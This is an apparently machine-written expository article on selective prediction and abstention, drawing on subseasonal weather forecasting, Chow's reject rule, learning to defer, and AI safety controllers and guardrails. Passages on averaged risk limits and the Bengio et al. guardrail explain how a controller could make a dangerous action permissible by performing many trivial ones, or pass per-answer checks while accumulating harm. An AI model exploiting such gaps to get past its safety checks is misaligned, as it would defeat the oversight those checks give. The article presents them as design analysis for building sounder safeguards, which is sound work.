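# Selective prediction and abstention when a system's own predictability is low

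## Abstention and the states in which a system can predict

Selective prediction pairs a predictor with a rule that determines, case by case, whether to use its output. When the rule rejects a case, the predictor abstains, which means withholding either the forecast or the action that depends on it. This approach suits any system that can be forecast well at some times and badly at others. Weather three to six weeks ahead is a well-measured example.

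In November 2026 a strong El Niño, the recurring warming of the eastern tropical Pacific, was under way. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) put the main temperature index at 2.5°C above normal, with a roughly 60% chance of an event stronger than any since 1950. Water that warm moves tropical rainfall for months and shifts the jet stream thousands of kilometres away, so forecasters at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) could predict some features of the coming winter. NOAA's *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook* (2026) forecasts a warmer North and a wetter South and East.

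In many other weeks, forecasts at this range are close to worthless. *A Priori Identification of Skillful Extratropical Subseasonal Forecasts* (Albers and Newman, 2019) compared past winter forecast maps of air pressure over the Pacific with the maps that later occurred. The forecasts came from a leading European weather model and from Albers and Newman's own simple statistical model. A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 is a common minimum for calling such a forecast useful. With the European model at week 3, only the third of forecasts that their method had ranked highest in advance typically reached it. About 20% of forecasts did at week 4, and about 10% at weeks 5 and 6. The rest were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

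El Niño does not guarantee an accurate forecast either. Albers and Newman point out that forecast skill varies a good deal even when the Pacific is far from normal, and the Climate Prediction Center described the usual effects of the 2026 event as more likely, "though not guaranteed".

Better models have not solved the problem. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) describe a machine-learning model that matches the European centre's physics-based model in forecasts for weeks 2 to 6 and uses about 200 times less energy. They still call this range a "predictability desert", where forecast skill is intermittent.

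### Why the starting state matters

Predictability is how accurately anyone can forecast the outcome from the current state over a stated horizon. It varies from state to state for two main reasons.

Predictability varies partly because small errors grow faster from some starting points than from others. Nobody measures the atmosphere exactly, and in a chaotic system the gap between the true state and the estimated one widens until the forecast is no better than a guess. Suppose the initial error is 1/64 the size of ordinary weather variation, so it must double six times to match it. The forecast becomes useless after twelve days if errors double every two days, and after twenty-four if they double every four, even with the same instruments and model. Real flows differ in this way. Mariotti, Baggett and colleagues report in *Windows of Opportunity for Skillful Forecasts Subseasonal to Seasonal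 and Beyond* that medium-range forecasts for Europe are least accurate under European blocking, when a stalled high-pressure system diverts the usual westerly flow. They are most accurate in the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, when the pressure contrast across that ocean is weak.

The other reason is that slow, large-scale patterns sometimes constrain faster changes in the weather. El Niño lasts for months. The Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of tropical storms that travels east along the equator over 30 to 60 days, disturbs the weather at higher latitudes one to two weeks later. About every other winter, the ring of winds high in the stratosphere around the North Pole breaks down. It takes weeks to recover, so surface forecasts can improve for three to six weeks afterwards. These patterns shift the odds for a weekly average, but they don't make it possible to predict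 a particular storm a month ahead. Mariotti and colleagues call the periods when such patterns improve forecasts windows of opportunity, and a forecast made from one is a forecast of opportunity.

Albers and Newman put the second mechanism into a formula. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio: the size of the predictable shift divided by the size of the unpredictable variation around it. The correlation to expect from a perfect model is then

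ρ = S / √(1 + S²)

The expected correlation is 0.24 in a week when the signal-to-noise ratio S is 0.25, which is too low to be useful, but it rises to 0.6 in a week when S is 0.75, which is above the minimum. The noise can be the same in both weeks, with only the signal changing. Albers and Newman found that changes in the signal accounted for most of the differences in predictability among the winter forecasts they studied.

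Whether a state is predictable depends on what is being predicted. Pérez-Carrasquilla and Molina (2024), in *An Earth-System-Oriented View of the S2S Predictability of North American Weather Regimes*, trained models to predict, one to eight weeks ahead, which of four circulation patterns would dominate a given week. Predictability was higher in autumn and winter, particularly for two of the four patterns. Different starting conditions matter for El Niño forecasts. In *Precursors, Pathways, and State-Dependent Reliability of Long-range ENSO Prediction* (2026), forecasts for December were best when, the previous February, the Pacific surface was cold and heat was stored beneath the western part of the ocean.

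### Noise, thin data and silent error

A forecast can fail for three reasons that call for different remedies.

In a given state, the system may be noisy, so that the same observable state leads to many different outcomes and more data will not narrow them. Or the outcome might be predictable, but the model has too little data on similar cases to learn it, and more data would help. Or the model may be wrong without any sign of it, producing a narrow, confident forecast that is false.

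*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) separates uncertainty caused by limited data from uncertainty that remains when data is plentiful. Lorenz '96 is a simplified model of the atmosphere, used here with eight large-scale variables, each coupled to 32 small, fast ones. The forecast model tracks only the large variables and has to estimate how the small ones affect them. In one version, the researchers fitted a curve to this effect and kept every curve that was plausible given the data. With plentiful data, the plausible curves converged to what looked like a single line, so the uncertainty from limited data had almost vanished. The data points were still scattered around the line, because the same large-scale state is compatible with many arrangements of the small variables. Treating the disagreement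 among the curves as the total uncertainty would therefore have led to badly overconfident forecasts.

Operational forecasters estimate uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or different models, and measuring how much the forecasts disagree (the ensemble spread). Kühbacher and colleagues note that the spread often understates the actual error.

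Windows of opportunity are rare, so, as Schloer and colleagues point out, they leave few examples to learn from. A learned model can therefore have little training data for the states in which nature is most predictable.

Abstention can handle noise and sparse data if its trigger responds to them. Silent error is much harder to handle because, by definition, there is no visible sign of it when it happens.

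### Coverage and selective risk

The standard vocabulary comes from machine learning. A predictor f turns an input x into a prediction f(x). A selection score s(x) is a number, such as the signal-to-noise ratio above, that is supposed to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. A threshold τ turns the score into a decision:

g(x) = 1 (accept) if s(x) ≥ τ, and g(x) = 0 (abstain) otherwise

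*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as the pair (f, g), and *SelectiveNet* (2019) uses the same pair for any prediction task, including the prediction of quantities. Two numbers describe its performance. Coverage is the share of cases that the system accepts. Selective risk is the average loss among accepted cases only, where the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction f(X) was once the true outcome Y is known:

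coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here E denotes the average over all cases the system might meet. On a test set, the formulas reduce to counting. The table lists ten invented forecasts in order of score, with a loss of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk from setting the threshold at that row's score.

| Case | Score | Forecast | Coverage | Selective risk |
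|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.70 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.65 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 0.55 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 8 | 0.45 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 33% |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 4/10 = 40% |

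Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. Without abstention, the predictor is wrong 40% of the time. With the threshold at 0.65, it answers six cases in ten and gets one of those six wrong. More abstention usually lowers the risk, but raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.80 increases it to 25%, because the predictor drops two correct forecasts and keeps the confident mistake in case 4.

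*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A designer can set a maximum risk and maximise coverage. In the table, a 20% limit on risk allows 60% coverage. Alternatively, the designer can set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. If the system must answer at least 70% of cases, the lowest risk is 25%, at 80% coverage. Ten cases are far too few to trust either figure. One more error among the first six would raise the risk at 60% coverage from 17% to 33%.

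Weather researchers plot a very similar curve. Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, predicted summer temperatures in the midwestern United States, then discarded the predictions closest to normal, a few at a time, and plotted the skill of the rest, which rose markedly. The selection score here is the prediction's distance from normal, which a forecaster knows before the outcome.

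Selective risk leaves out the rejected cases, so a system that accepts one easy case in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero and still be useless. To judge the trade-off between errors and abstentions, one has to assign a loss to abstaining. Chow's rule does this by accepting a case only if the expected loss from an error is lower than the loss from abstaining.

### Calibration and ranking

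A selection score can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of being right are right. It ranks well if it places the right cases above the wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other, as an example with only four cases can show.

| Case | Forecast | Score A | Score B |
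|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Score A gives each of the four forecasts a 50% chance of being right, and half of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank the forecasts, so any threshold accepts all four or none. Score B ranks them perfectly, and a threshold of 0.98 accepts the two right forecasts and rejects the two wrong ones. But its values are far too high as probabilities, averaging 97.5% when only half the forecasts are right. An operator who read them literally and accepted anything above 0.95 would expect almost no errors, but half the accepted forecasts would be wrong.

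Whether calibration matters as well as ranking depends on how the designer sets the threshold. If the designer picks it from a risk-coverage curve on test data, only ranking matters, because any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order gives the same curve. If the designer derives it from a limit such as "at most a 1% chance of harm", the scores must also be calibrated. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) examines whether the accepted cases are calibrated among themselves, by plotting calibration instead of risk against coverage.

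Seasonal forecasters have long relied on something like score A. Their users expect forecasts "on time, all the time", in the words of Mariotti and colleagues, so when there is no signal the forecasters issue the long-run frequencies for the season. This practice is honest and well calibrated, and it serves as a fallback when the main system abstains. Mariotti and colleagues warn, however, that the calibration methods behind it may understate the probabilities during windows of opportunity, when forecasts can be most useful.

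### From forecasts to a safety controller

So far abstaining has only meant withholding a forecast, but the stakes change when a machine acts on its predictions. A safety controller checks each action an automated system proposes and lets it through only if it passes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general scheme for such a check, with three parts. A world model describes the effects of a given action. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier works out whether the action, or the system that proposes it, meets the specification according to the world model. Its result may be a formal proof or, more modestly, an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

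In a self-driving car, for example, the planner might propose to overtake. The world model predicts how nearby traffic will move, the specification sets a minimum clearance and a maximum chance of breaching it, and the verifier computes a bound on that chance. If the bound is within the limit, the car pulls out. Otherwise the fallback takes over, perhaps by staying in lane and slowing down. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on a trustworthy backup of this kind because simply switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe. They also want monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

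Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme in 2024, partly to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such "gatekeepers". Fast progress in frontier AI later led ARIA to back a broad verification toolkit instead of specialised AI systems, according to its interview with Dalrymple, the programme's director (ARIA, 2025).

Any guarantee from this scheme is relative to the world model, and an obvious objection is that the world may be too chaotic to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verification can account for the world model's uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on some assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This last point seems the weakest, since a system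 can do harm by making mistakes in a situation that nobody can predict.

They illustrate the first point with a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 100 steps, this bound is about 90% for ε = 0.001 and about 13% for ε = 0.02. The illustration uses the same ε for every state. If predictability varies as it does in the atmosphere, a single cautious ε will block actions that are safe in predictable states, and a single average ε will allow actions that are dangerous in unpredictable ones.

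That suggests a selective controller, which computes a predictability score for the current state, acts when the score is high, and otherwise hands over to the fallback or to a person. (Handing over to a person or another decision-maker is called deferral.) Acting only in states detected as predictable helps a safety controller avoid checks based on bad forecasts, but a predictable state can still be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors also enter through observation, evaluation and execution. The detector may also be wrong without any sign of it, especially since many learned models are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations", as Dalrymple and colleagues put it. The fallback has consequences too. A forecaster can abstain in nine weeks out of ten with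 little harm, but a car that brakes in the fast lane whenever traffic becomes hard to predict is still acting, and doing so when the result is hardest to foresee.

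## What abstaining does and when it is better than acting

The designer of a selective system first has to decide what the system does when it abstains and how harmful that would be. The harm can vary with the situation. For example, a car that abstains by stopping could be on an empty roadside or in the middle of a junction.

Sometimes abstaining only means waiting for more evidence. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) describes a system for cars that receive radio reports of hazards ahead from other vehicles, some of which may send false reports. Each car weights the reports by how much it trusts the sender, how close the sender was to the hazard and how recent the report is. It decides whether the hazard is real only when one side of the evidence outweighs the other by a set margin. Until then, it keeps collecting reports as it approaches.

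A car can wait only until it arrives, so the system needs an explicit policy for cars that are still unsure then. Cars that drive on will run into every real hazard they failed to confirm, while cars that turn off will make a needless detour for every false alarm they failed to dismiss. In simulations with fourteen kinds of attack, cars that made their best guess at that point missed fewer hazards and made fewer needless detours than cars under a rule that always forced a yes or no. Designers of earlier systems rejected waiting as too slow or treated an undecided case as unacceptable. The simulations support waiting where new reports keep arriving, but when a state is unpredictable because of noise, waiting may not provide any information that resolves the uncertainty.

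### Chow's rule

Suppose that abstaining always costs the same amount, c. Let r(x) be the expected loss from answering in state x, and let g(x) be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The expected loss over all the states the system might meet is then

E[g(X) · r(X) + (1 − g(X)) · c] = c + E[g(X) · (r(X) − c)]

The choice in one state does not affect the loss in any other, so the designer can minimise this expression one state at a time. Answering in state x adds r(x) − c to the total, so the best rule is to answer when r(x) < c and abstain when r(x) > c, with either choice equally good when r(x) = c. This is Chow's rule, which goes back to Chow's 1957 work and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

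If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, r(x) is the probability of being wrong. With c = 0.2, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the decision is the same whether that probability is 88% or 96%. So for a fixed c, the probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold.

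Some errors are worse than others. Suppose that missing a hazard has a loss of 9, a needless detour has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.3, and let h be the probability that the hazard is real. The expected loss is 9h for driving on and 1 − h for taking the detour. The car should drive on if h is below about 3%, take the detour if h is above 70%, and abstain in between. If abstaining had a loss above 0.9, it would never be worthwhile, because the better of the other two options has an expected loss of at most 0.9, which occurs at h = 10%. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derives the general limit, which is the product of the losses from the two errors divided by their sum.

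Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. The system is wrong on cases at the threshold with probability c. If lowering the threshold slightly makes it reject one more case in a hundred, it therefore avoids c/100 errors per case, or one error in every 500 cases when c = 0.2. If the probabilities are correct, adding up these changes gives the error rate at any threshold without checking the outcomes.

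### Setting a price, a coverage or a maximum risk

Many designers cannot put a number on c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) note in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that this is especially hard when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as missed tumours and minutes of a doctor's time. Pietraszek found in simulations that the value of c had a large effect on how often the classifier abstained.

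The alternatives to Chow's version are to set a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk, either of which picks a point on the risk-coverage curve. Some of the literature, including *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), uses "selective prediction" only for these two and calls Chow's version "learning to reject". Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule. The system accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and rejects those above it, and the formulations differ only in how they set the threshold. Cases exactly at the threshold are accepted or rejected at random if that is needed to meet the target.

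Any abstention threshold implies a judgment about how bad an abstention is compared with an error, even if the designer never states one. If a coverage target of 60% puts the threshold at an error probability of 0.2, the system treats five abstentions as being as bad as one error. It is worth working out this ratio and checking whether it is defensible.

A coverage target suits a system whose rejected cases go to people with limited time. Pietraszek calculates the largest share the system can reject by dividing the rate at which people can review cases by the rate at which cases arrive. If 1,000 cases arrive each hour and the reviewers can handle 150, the system may abstain on at most 15%. But it then has to accept the other 85%, even on a day when most of them are dangerous.

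A maximum risk suits a case like Pietraszek's example of a medical test, which has to meet a stated standard with as few abstentions as possible. But the limit applies to the average over accepted cases, so some of them can be much riskier than the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and five cases have probabilities of harm of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The first four average 9.25%, so the system accepts them all, including the one at twice the limit. If three cases with no risk are added, the average over all eight is 9.6%, and the system also accepts the 40% case, although its risk hasn't changed. A controller under such a limit could therefore make a dangerous action permissible by performing enough trivial ones.

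Chow's threshold does not shift in this way when the mix of cases changes. For a safety controller, this is a strong reason to estimate the loss from abstaining, even roughly, and to use a coverage or risk limit as an additional check.

### When the fallback can do harm

Most fallbacks don't have a fixed cost, because what happens after abstention also depends on the state. An expert, for example, can also be wrong. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the version of Chow's rule for this situation. The system should defer if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, where c is now only the cost of calling the expert. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of misreading a blurred scan, a doctor has a 28% chance, and a consultation costs as much as 0.05 errors. The model should answer despite its uncertainty, because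 consulting the doctor would prevent only 0.02 errors on average. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the expert's reliability vary over time, so the right decision for the same case may be to defer at one time and to answer at another.

The same reasoning applies to a controller. Let p(x) be the probability of harm if it acts in state x, and q(x) the probability of harm under the fallback. Let L be the loss from harm, and b the benefit of acting. The expected loss is p(x)L − b from acting and q(x)L from the fallback, so the controller should act when

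p(x) < q(x) + b/L

Chow's rule is the special case in which q is the same everywhere. The formula assumes that the harm is equally bad whether the system acts or abstains. If a collision at speed would be worse than being hit while stationary, each probability must be weighted by its own loss.

Suppose a car has stopped and its planner proposes to drive on. The harm L is 10,000 times as large as the benefit b of continuing the journey, so b/L = 0.0001. The probability of harm from driving on is p = 0.001. The table compares two places where the car might be, using invented probabilities and losses in units of b.

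| Where the car is | Harm if it drives on (p) | Harm if it stays (q) | Threshold (q + b/L) | Expected loss, driving on | Expected loss, staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty roadside | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 9 | 2 | stay |
| In a junction | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0041 | 9 | 40 | drive on |

Driving on is equally dangerous in both places, but it is the right choice only in the junction. If the designer assumed that stopping is harmless, the controller would set q to zero, compare 0.001 with 0.0001, and stay stopped in both places.

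A worse forecast need not change either decision. Suppose the traffic is hard to predict and p could be anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.002. That whole range is above the roadside threshold and below the junction threshold, so the car should still stay at the roadside and leave the junction. Uncertainty about p matters when the plausible range includes the threshold. Traffic that is hard to predict is also dangerous to a stationary car, so q may be higher too. Predictability alone therefore does not determine whether the car should act or abstain.

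This rule is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of q. The risk of stopping is easy to overlook because stopping looks like doing nothing, but a stationary car can block a junction, as stalled robotaxis did in December 2025. A controller that rarely stops in junctions will have little data on what happens when it does. The value of q also depends on which fallbacks are still available, so it can rise while the controller is deciding.

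### A guardrail that measures harm relative to abstaining

A guardrail is a check that blocks a proposed action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. It is part of the paper's design for "Scientist AI", a system trained to estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, without any reward for the effects of its answers.

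People first specify a harmful event. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of that event if the answer goes out (p) and if the system withholds it (q). The comparison uses log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and counts only increases:

Δ = max(0, logit(p) − logit(q))

The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. Bengio and colleagues intend the same kind of check for other actions. Δ is about 1.6 for the car at the roadside and zero in the junction, because driving on from there lowers the risk.

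This measure accounts for the fallback, but it differs from the cost rule above. When harm is rare, Δ is close to ln(p/q), so α limits how many times larger the risk may become. A threshold of 0.7 lets the risk roughly double, whether from one in a billion to two in a billion or from 1% to 2%. At the junction, it would let the car drive on even if p were 0.006, since Δ would be only 0.41. Under the cost rule, the car should stay, because the expected loss is 59 from driving on and 40 from staying. The formula for Δ also has no term for the benefit of acting, so the choice of α has to allow for it.

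Ignorance does not automatically trigger this guardrail either. Suppose an action is unfamiliar and the risk from abstaining is 0.0002. A cautious predictor might assign a 10% chance that the action raises the risk to 0.01, which makes p about 0.0012 and Δ about 1.8. A predictor that assigns no probability to that possibility will estimate the same risk with and without the action, so Δ will be zero and the guardrail will allow the action. Bengio and colleagues rely on the first kind of predictor, whose probabilities reflect all the explanations consistent with the data.

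The threshold α applies to one answer at a time. A separate limit, called A_safe, applies to the whole deployment and compares the guarded system with one that abstains on every query. The check on each answer uses the predictor's own probability estimates, while the deployment limit uses the probabilities that ideal reasoning from the same data and starting assumptions would give. A predictor that consistently underestimates harm can therefore pass every check on its answers and still count as dangerous.

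Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the harmful event has a one-in-a-million chance under constant abstention, and each answer raises its log-odds by 0.01, below a threshold of 0.02. If the increases simply add, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, and the probability of harm reaches about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that checking each answer does not by itself keep the deployment within its limit. Anyone deploying the system has to establish how the increases combine. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing the total allowance among the answers in advance or keeping a running risk budget.

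Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that breaches the deployment limit. The bound is small if such predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well and training does not favour them. In practice, neither condition can be computed directly. The argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated underestimates of risk. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the mistakes one would expect in states the system predicts badly.

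Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option and that nothing happens by default when the system abstains. Where abstaining is risky, they write, the right threshold "requires separate analysis", and a system that takes actions needs a cautious default action or policy to fall back on. The deployment limit is a weak safeguard in such settings. If a fleet of cars that always stopped had a 50% chance of causing a serious accident, a fleet with a 40% chance would show no excess harm.

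In the car example, α in the separate analysis would have to be about 0.41 at the roadside and 0.025 in the junction to reproduce the cost rule. The threshold is much stricter in the junction because the risk of staying there is already high, so even a small proportional increase adds a lot of expected harm.

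## Scores that detect predictable states

The easiest selection scores to obtain are produced with the forecast, while others require separate training or a record of the system's past mistakes. The scores also detect different problems, so the choice depends on whether the builder is most worried about noise, sparse data or errors that give no warning.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

If the system already runs an ensemble, its spread is the obvious score to try first. Suppose that M members forecast the values x₁ to x_M, with mean x̄. The spread is their standard deviation:

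spread = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (M − 1) )

In this setting, forecasters use "skill" to mean the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean over many cases. The spread-skill ratio is the root-mean-square spread of the ensemble across those cases, divided by that error. It is close to 1 if the true outcome behaves like one more member of a large ensemble. A ratio well below 1 means that the members are much closer to each other than to the true outcome.

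*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts rain up to 100 minutes ahead from five radar images, but whose ensemble forecasts have too little spread. On 8,096 test sequences from the United States, the ratio of spread to typical error for its 16-member ensemble was about 0.43 at every lead time. The small number of members does not explain this, because a perfect ensemble of 16 would have a ratio of about 0.97. The researchers also ranked the observed rain among the 16 forecasts. In a reliable ensemble every rank is equally common, but here the observation ranked lowest or highest too often, especially highest.

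Selection can still work when an ensemble's spread is too small. If the error were 2.3 times the spread in every state, multiplying the spread by 2.3 would correct it without changing the ranking of the cases. But an average ratio does not show whether the spread is larger in states where the error is larger. The table compares three invented ensembles, each tested on equal numbers of calm and stormy days.

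| Ensemble | Spread, calm | Spread, stormy | Error, calm | Error, stormy | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three have a perfect ratio. A spread threshold of 2 accepts the calm days with ensemble A, no days with B, and only the stormy days with C. To tell the ensembles apart, the builder has to group past cases by spread and compute the error in each group. Correlating spread with individual errors is less useful. If errors are normally distributed, even ensemble A's spread has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the size of the error, because chance affects how far each outcome lands from the forecast.

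Published ratios are usually averages of this kind. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports ratios approaching 1 for a 50-member machine-learning weather model, using forecasts started every 12 hours throughout 2020. This is good evidence that the ensemble is wide enough overall, but ensembles B and C would pass the same test.

Spread also depends on the method used to create the ensemble. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) applied four kinds of small disturbance to the starting states of three AI weather models. In one-day forecasts, the kind of disturbance explained 30–50% of the variation in spread for most variables, but less than 10% of the variation in error. A spread threshold tuned on one ensemble may therefore fail on another whose forecasts are just as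 accurate.

Errors that all the members share are a more serious problem. In the radar model, every member relies on the same calculation of how existing rain will move, and the model tends to miss storms that form without warning signs. All 16 members can therefore agree, wrongly, that an area will stay dry. At one heavy-rain threshold, the forecast area was only about a third as large as the area where that much rain fell.

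At longer range, spread has a different weakness, because it measures only the noise and misses changes in the signal. Albers and Newman found that the European model's spread was a significantly weaker and less consistent guide to the accuracy of winter forecasts than their signal-to-noise score. Changes in the signal accounted for most of the differences in accuracy among those forecasts.

### A predicted mean and standard deviation

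Running an ensemble multiplies the computing cost. A cheaper option is a single network with two outputs, a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, use such a network as their baseline. Training minimises

−log p = log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

where y is the true outcome and p is the probability density that a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives it. The first term penalises a large σ, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with σ. For a group of cases with a typical error of 3, the total is lowest at σ = 3, so σ comes to match the size of the errors in similar training cases. For 20% coverage, the system accepts the fifth of cases with the smallest σ.

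Barnes and Barnes checked σ by dividing each error by its predicted σ. The results had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, as they should. This check is stricter than the spread-skill ratio. Ensemble C would fail it, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, but ensemble B would still pass.

This score is designed to detect noise. It is less reliable where training data are scarce, because the network also predicts σ and can predict a small value in a state unlike any it was trained on. Training several networks separately can help, since they may disagree where data are scarce, as the fitted curves can in the Lorenz '96 experiment.

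When a controller must respect a safety limit, the forecast's distance from the limit divided by σ can be a better score than σ alone. Suppose that a car must keep a gap of at least 2 metres. It predicts a gap of 10 metres with σ = 3 in one situation, and a gap of 2.1 metres with σ = 0.5 in another. If the controller uses only forecasts with σ below 1, it falls back in the first situation, although the forecast is 2.7 standard deviations above the limit. It uses the forecast in the second, which is only 0.2 standard deviations above the limit. If the distance is measured from normal conditions instead of a safety limit, this score is the signal-to-noise ratio.

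### Learning to abstain during training

The two-output network has to fit every training case, including those that are pure noise. Barnes and Barnes propose a controlled abstention network, which reduces the influence of such cases during training. Its loss for one case is

L = −q log p − α log q, where q = min(1, (κ/σ)²)

The first term is the loss from the two-output network multiplied by a weight, q. The constant κ is the threshold above which σ counts as large. Barnes and Barnes first train the network with the ordinary loss, then set κ at the 90th percentile of σ on separate validation data. A case keeps its full weight if σ is at or below κ and gets a quarter of it if σ is twice κ.

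The second term penalizes reducing the weight. It is zero when q = 1 and grows as q falls, so the network incurs a penalty if it reduces the weighted error by raising every σ. The constant α scales this penalty and plays much the same role as the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule. The system abstains when σ exceeds a threshold τ.

With this loss, σ is no longer a good estimate of the error for rejected cases, though it is still useful as a warning. Suppose κ = 1 and the network is wrong by 3 on some case. The ordinary loss is lowest at σ = 3, but with α = 0.1 the abstention loss is lowest at about σ = 4.9.

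The builder can fix α, set τ equal to κ and let the coverage settle during training. Or the builder can choose a target coverage and have a feedback controller adjust α until the network abstains on roughly the right share of cases.

Barnes and Barnes tested both methods on synthetic data, so they knew which cases were predictable. The inputs were artificial maps of sea surface temperature, and a fixed formula turned each map into the value to predict. In 29% of the maps, the El Niño region was warmer than a set threshold, and these maps kept their original values. The researchers shuffled the values among the other maps, which made those values impossible to predict.

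With 8,000 training maps and α fixed at 0.1, the network's coverage settled at about 24%. This is close to the 29% of maps that are predictable, though the network must have missed at least a sixth of them. Its errors were lower than those of the two-output network at similar coverage.

This coverage depends on α as well as on the data. In another synthetic test, Barnes and Barnes corrupted 30% of the maps and used α = 0.05, and the network correctly settled on 70% coverage. A builder who doesn't know the true share of predictable states cannot check α this way. Part of the benefit may also come from not fitting noise. When the researchers added a standard penalty on large network weights, the two-output network came closer to the abstention network, which kept a clear advantage only at the lowest coverages. The synthetic data were also easier than real weather in some ways, because the maps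 were independent and the boundary between predictable and unpredictable states was sharp.

For classification, a companion paper, *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (2021), adds an extra output for abstaining. If p_y is the probability given to the true class and p_a the probability given to abstaining, the loss is

L = −log(p_y + p_a) − α log(1 − p_a)

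The first term is small if the network puts its probability on the true class or on abstaining, and the second term penalizes abstaining. In three synthetic tests, the best abstention networks were up to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary network at the same coverage.

One of these tests shows that abstention can improve training even when it cannot identify mislabeled cases later. The researchers gave wrong labels to a random 5% of the maps, so no score could detect the errors from the maps alone. At coverages of 40–80%, the best abstention networks were about as accurate as networks trained with all the wrong labels removed.

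### Predicting the error from recent history

The scores so far mostly come from the forecasting model itself. A builder with a record of past forecasts can instead train a second model to predict how wrong the first will be. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, using three public collections of monthly and quarterly time series (M1, M3 and Tourism). The largest set, the monthly data in M3, has 1,428 series. Two kinds of neural network forecast the next six months or four quarters.

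The method has four steps:

1. Go through the past dates in each series, forecast from each one using only earlier data, and record the error.
2. Replace each error with its percentile among the errors for the same series, so that series with different scales become comparable.
3. Train a model made of decision trees to predict this percentile from statistical features of the last 12 months or 8 quarters, such as trend and variability.
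4. Before making a new forecast, predict its error percentile and abstain if it is above a threshold.

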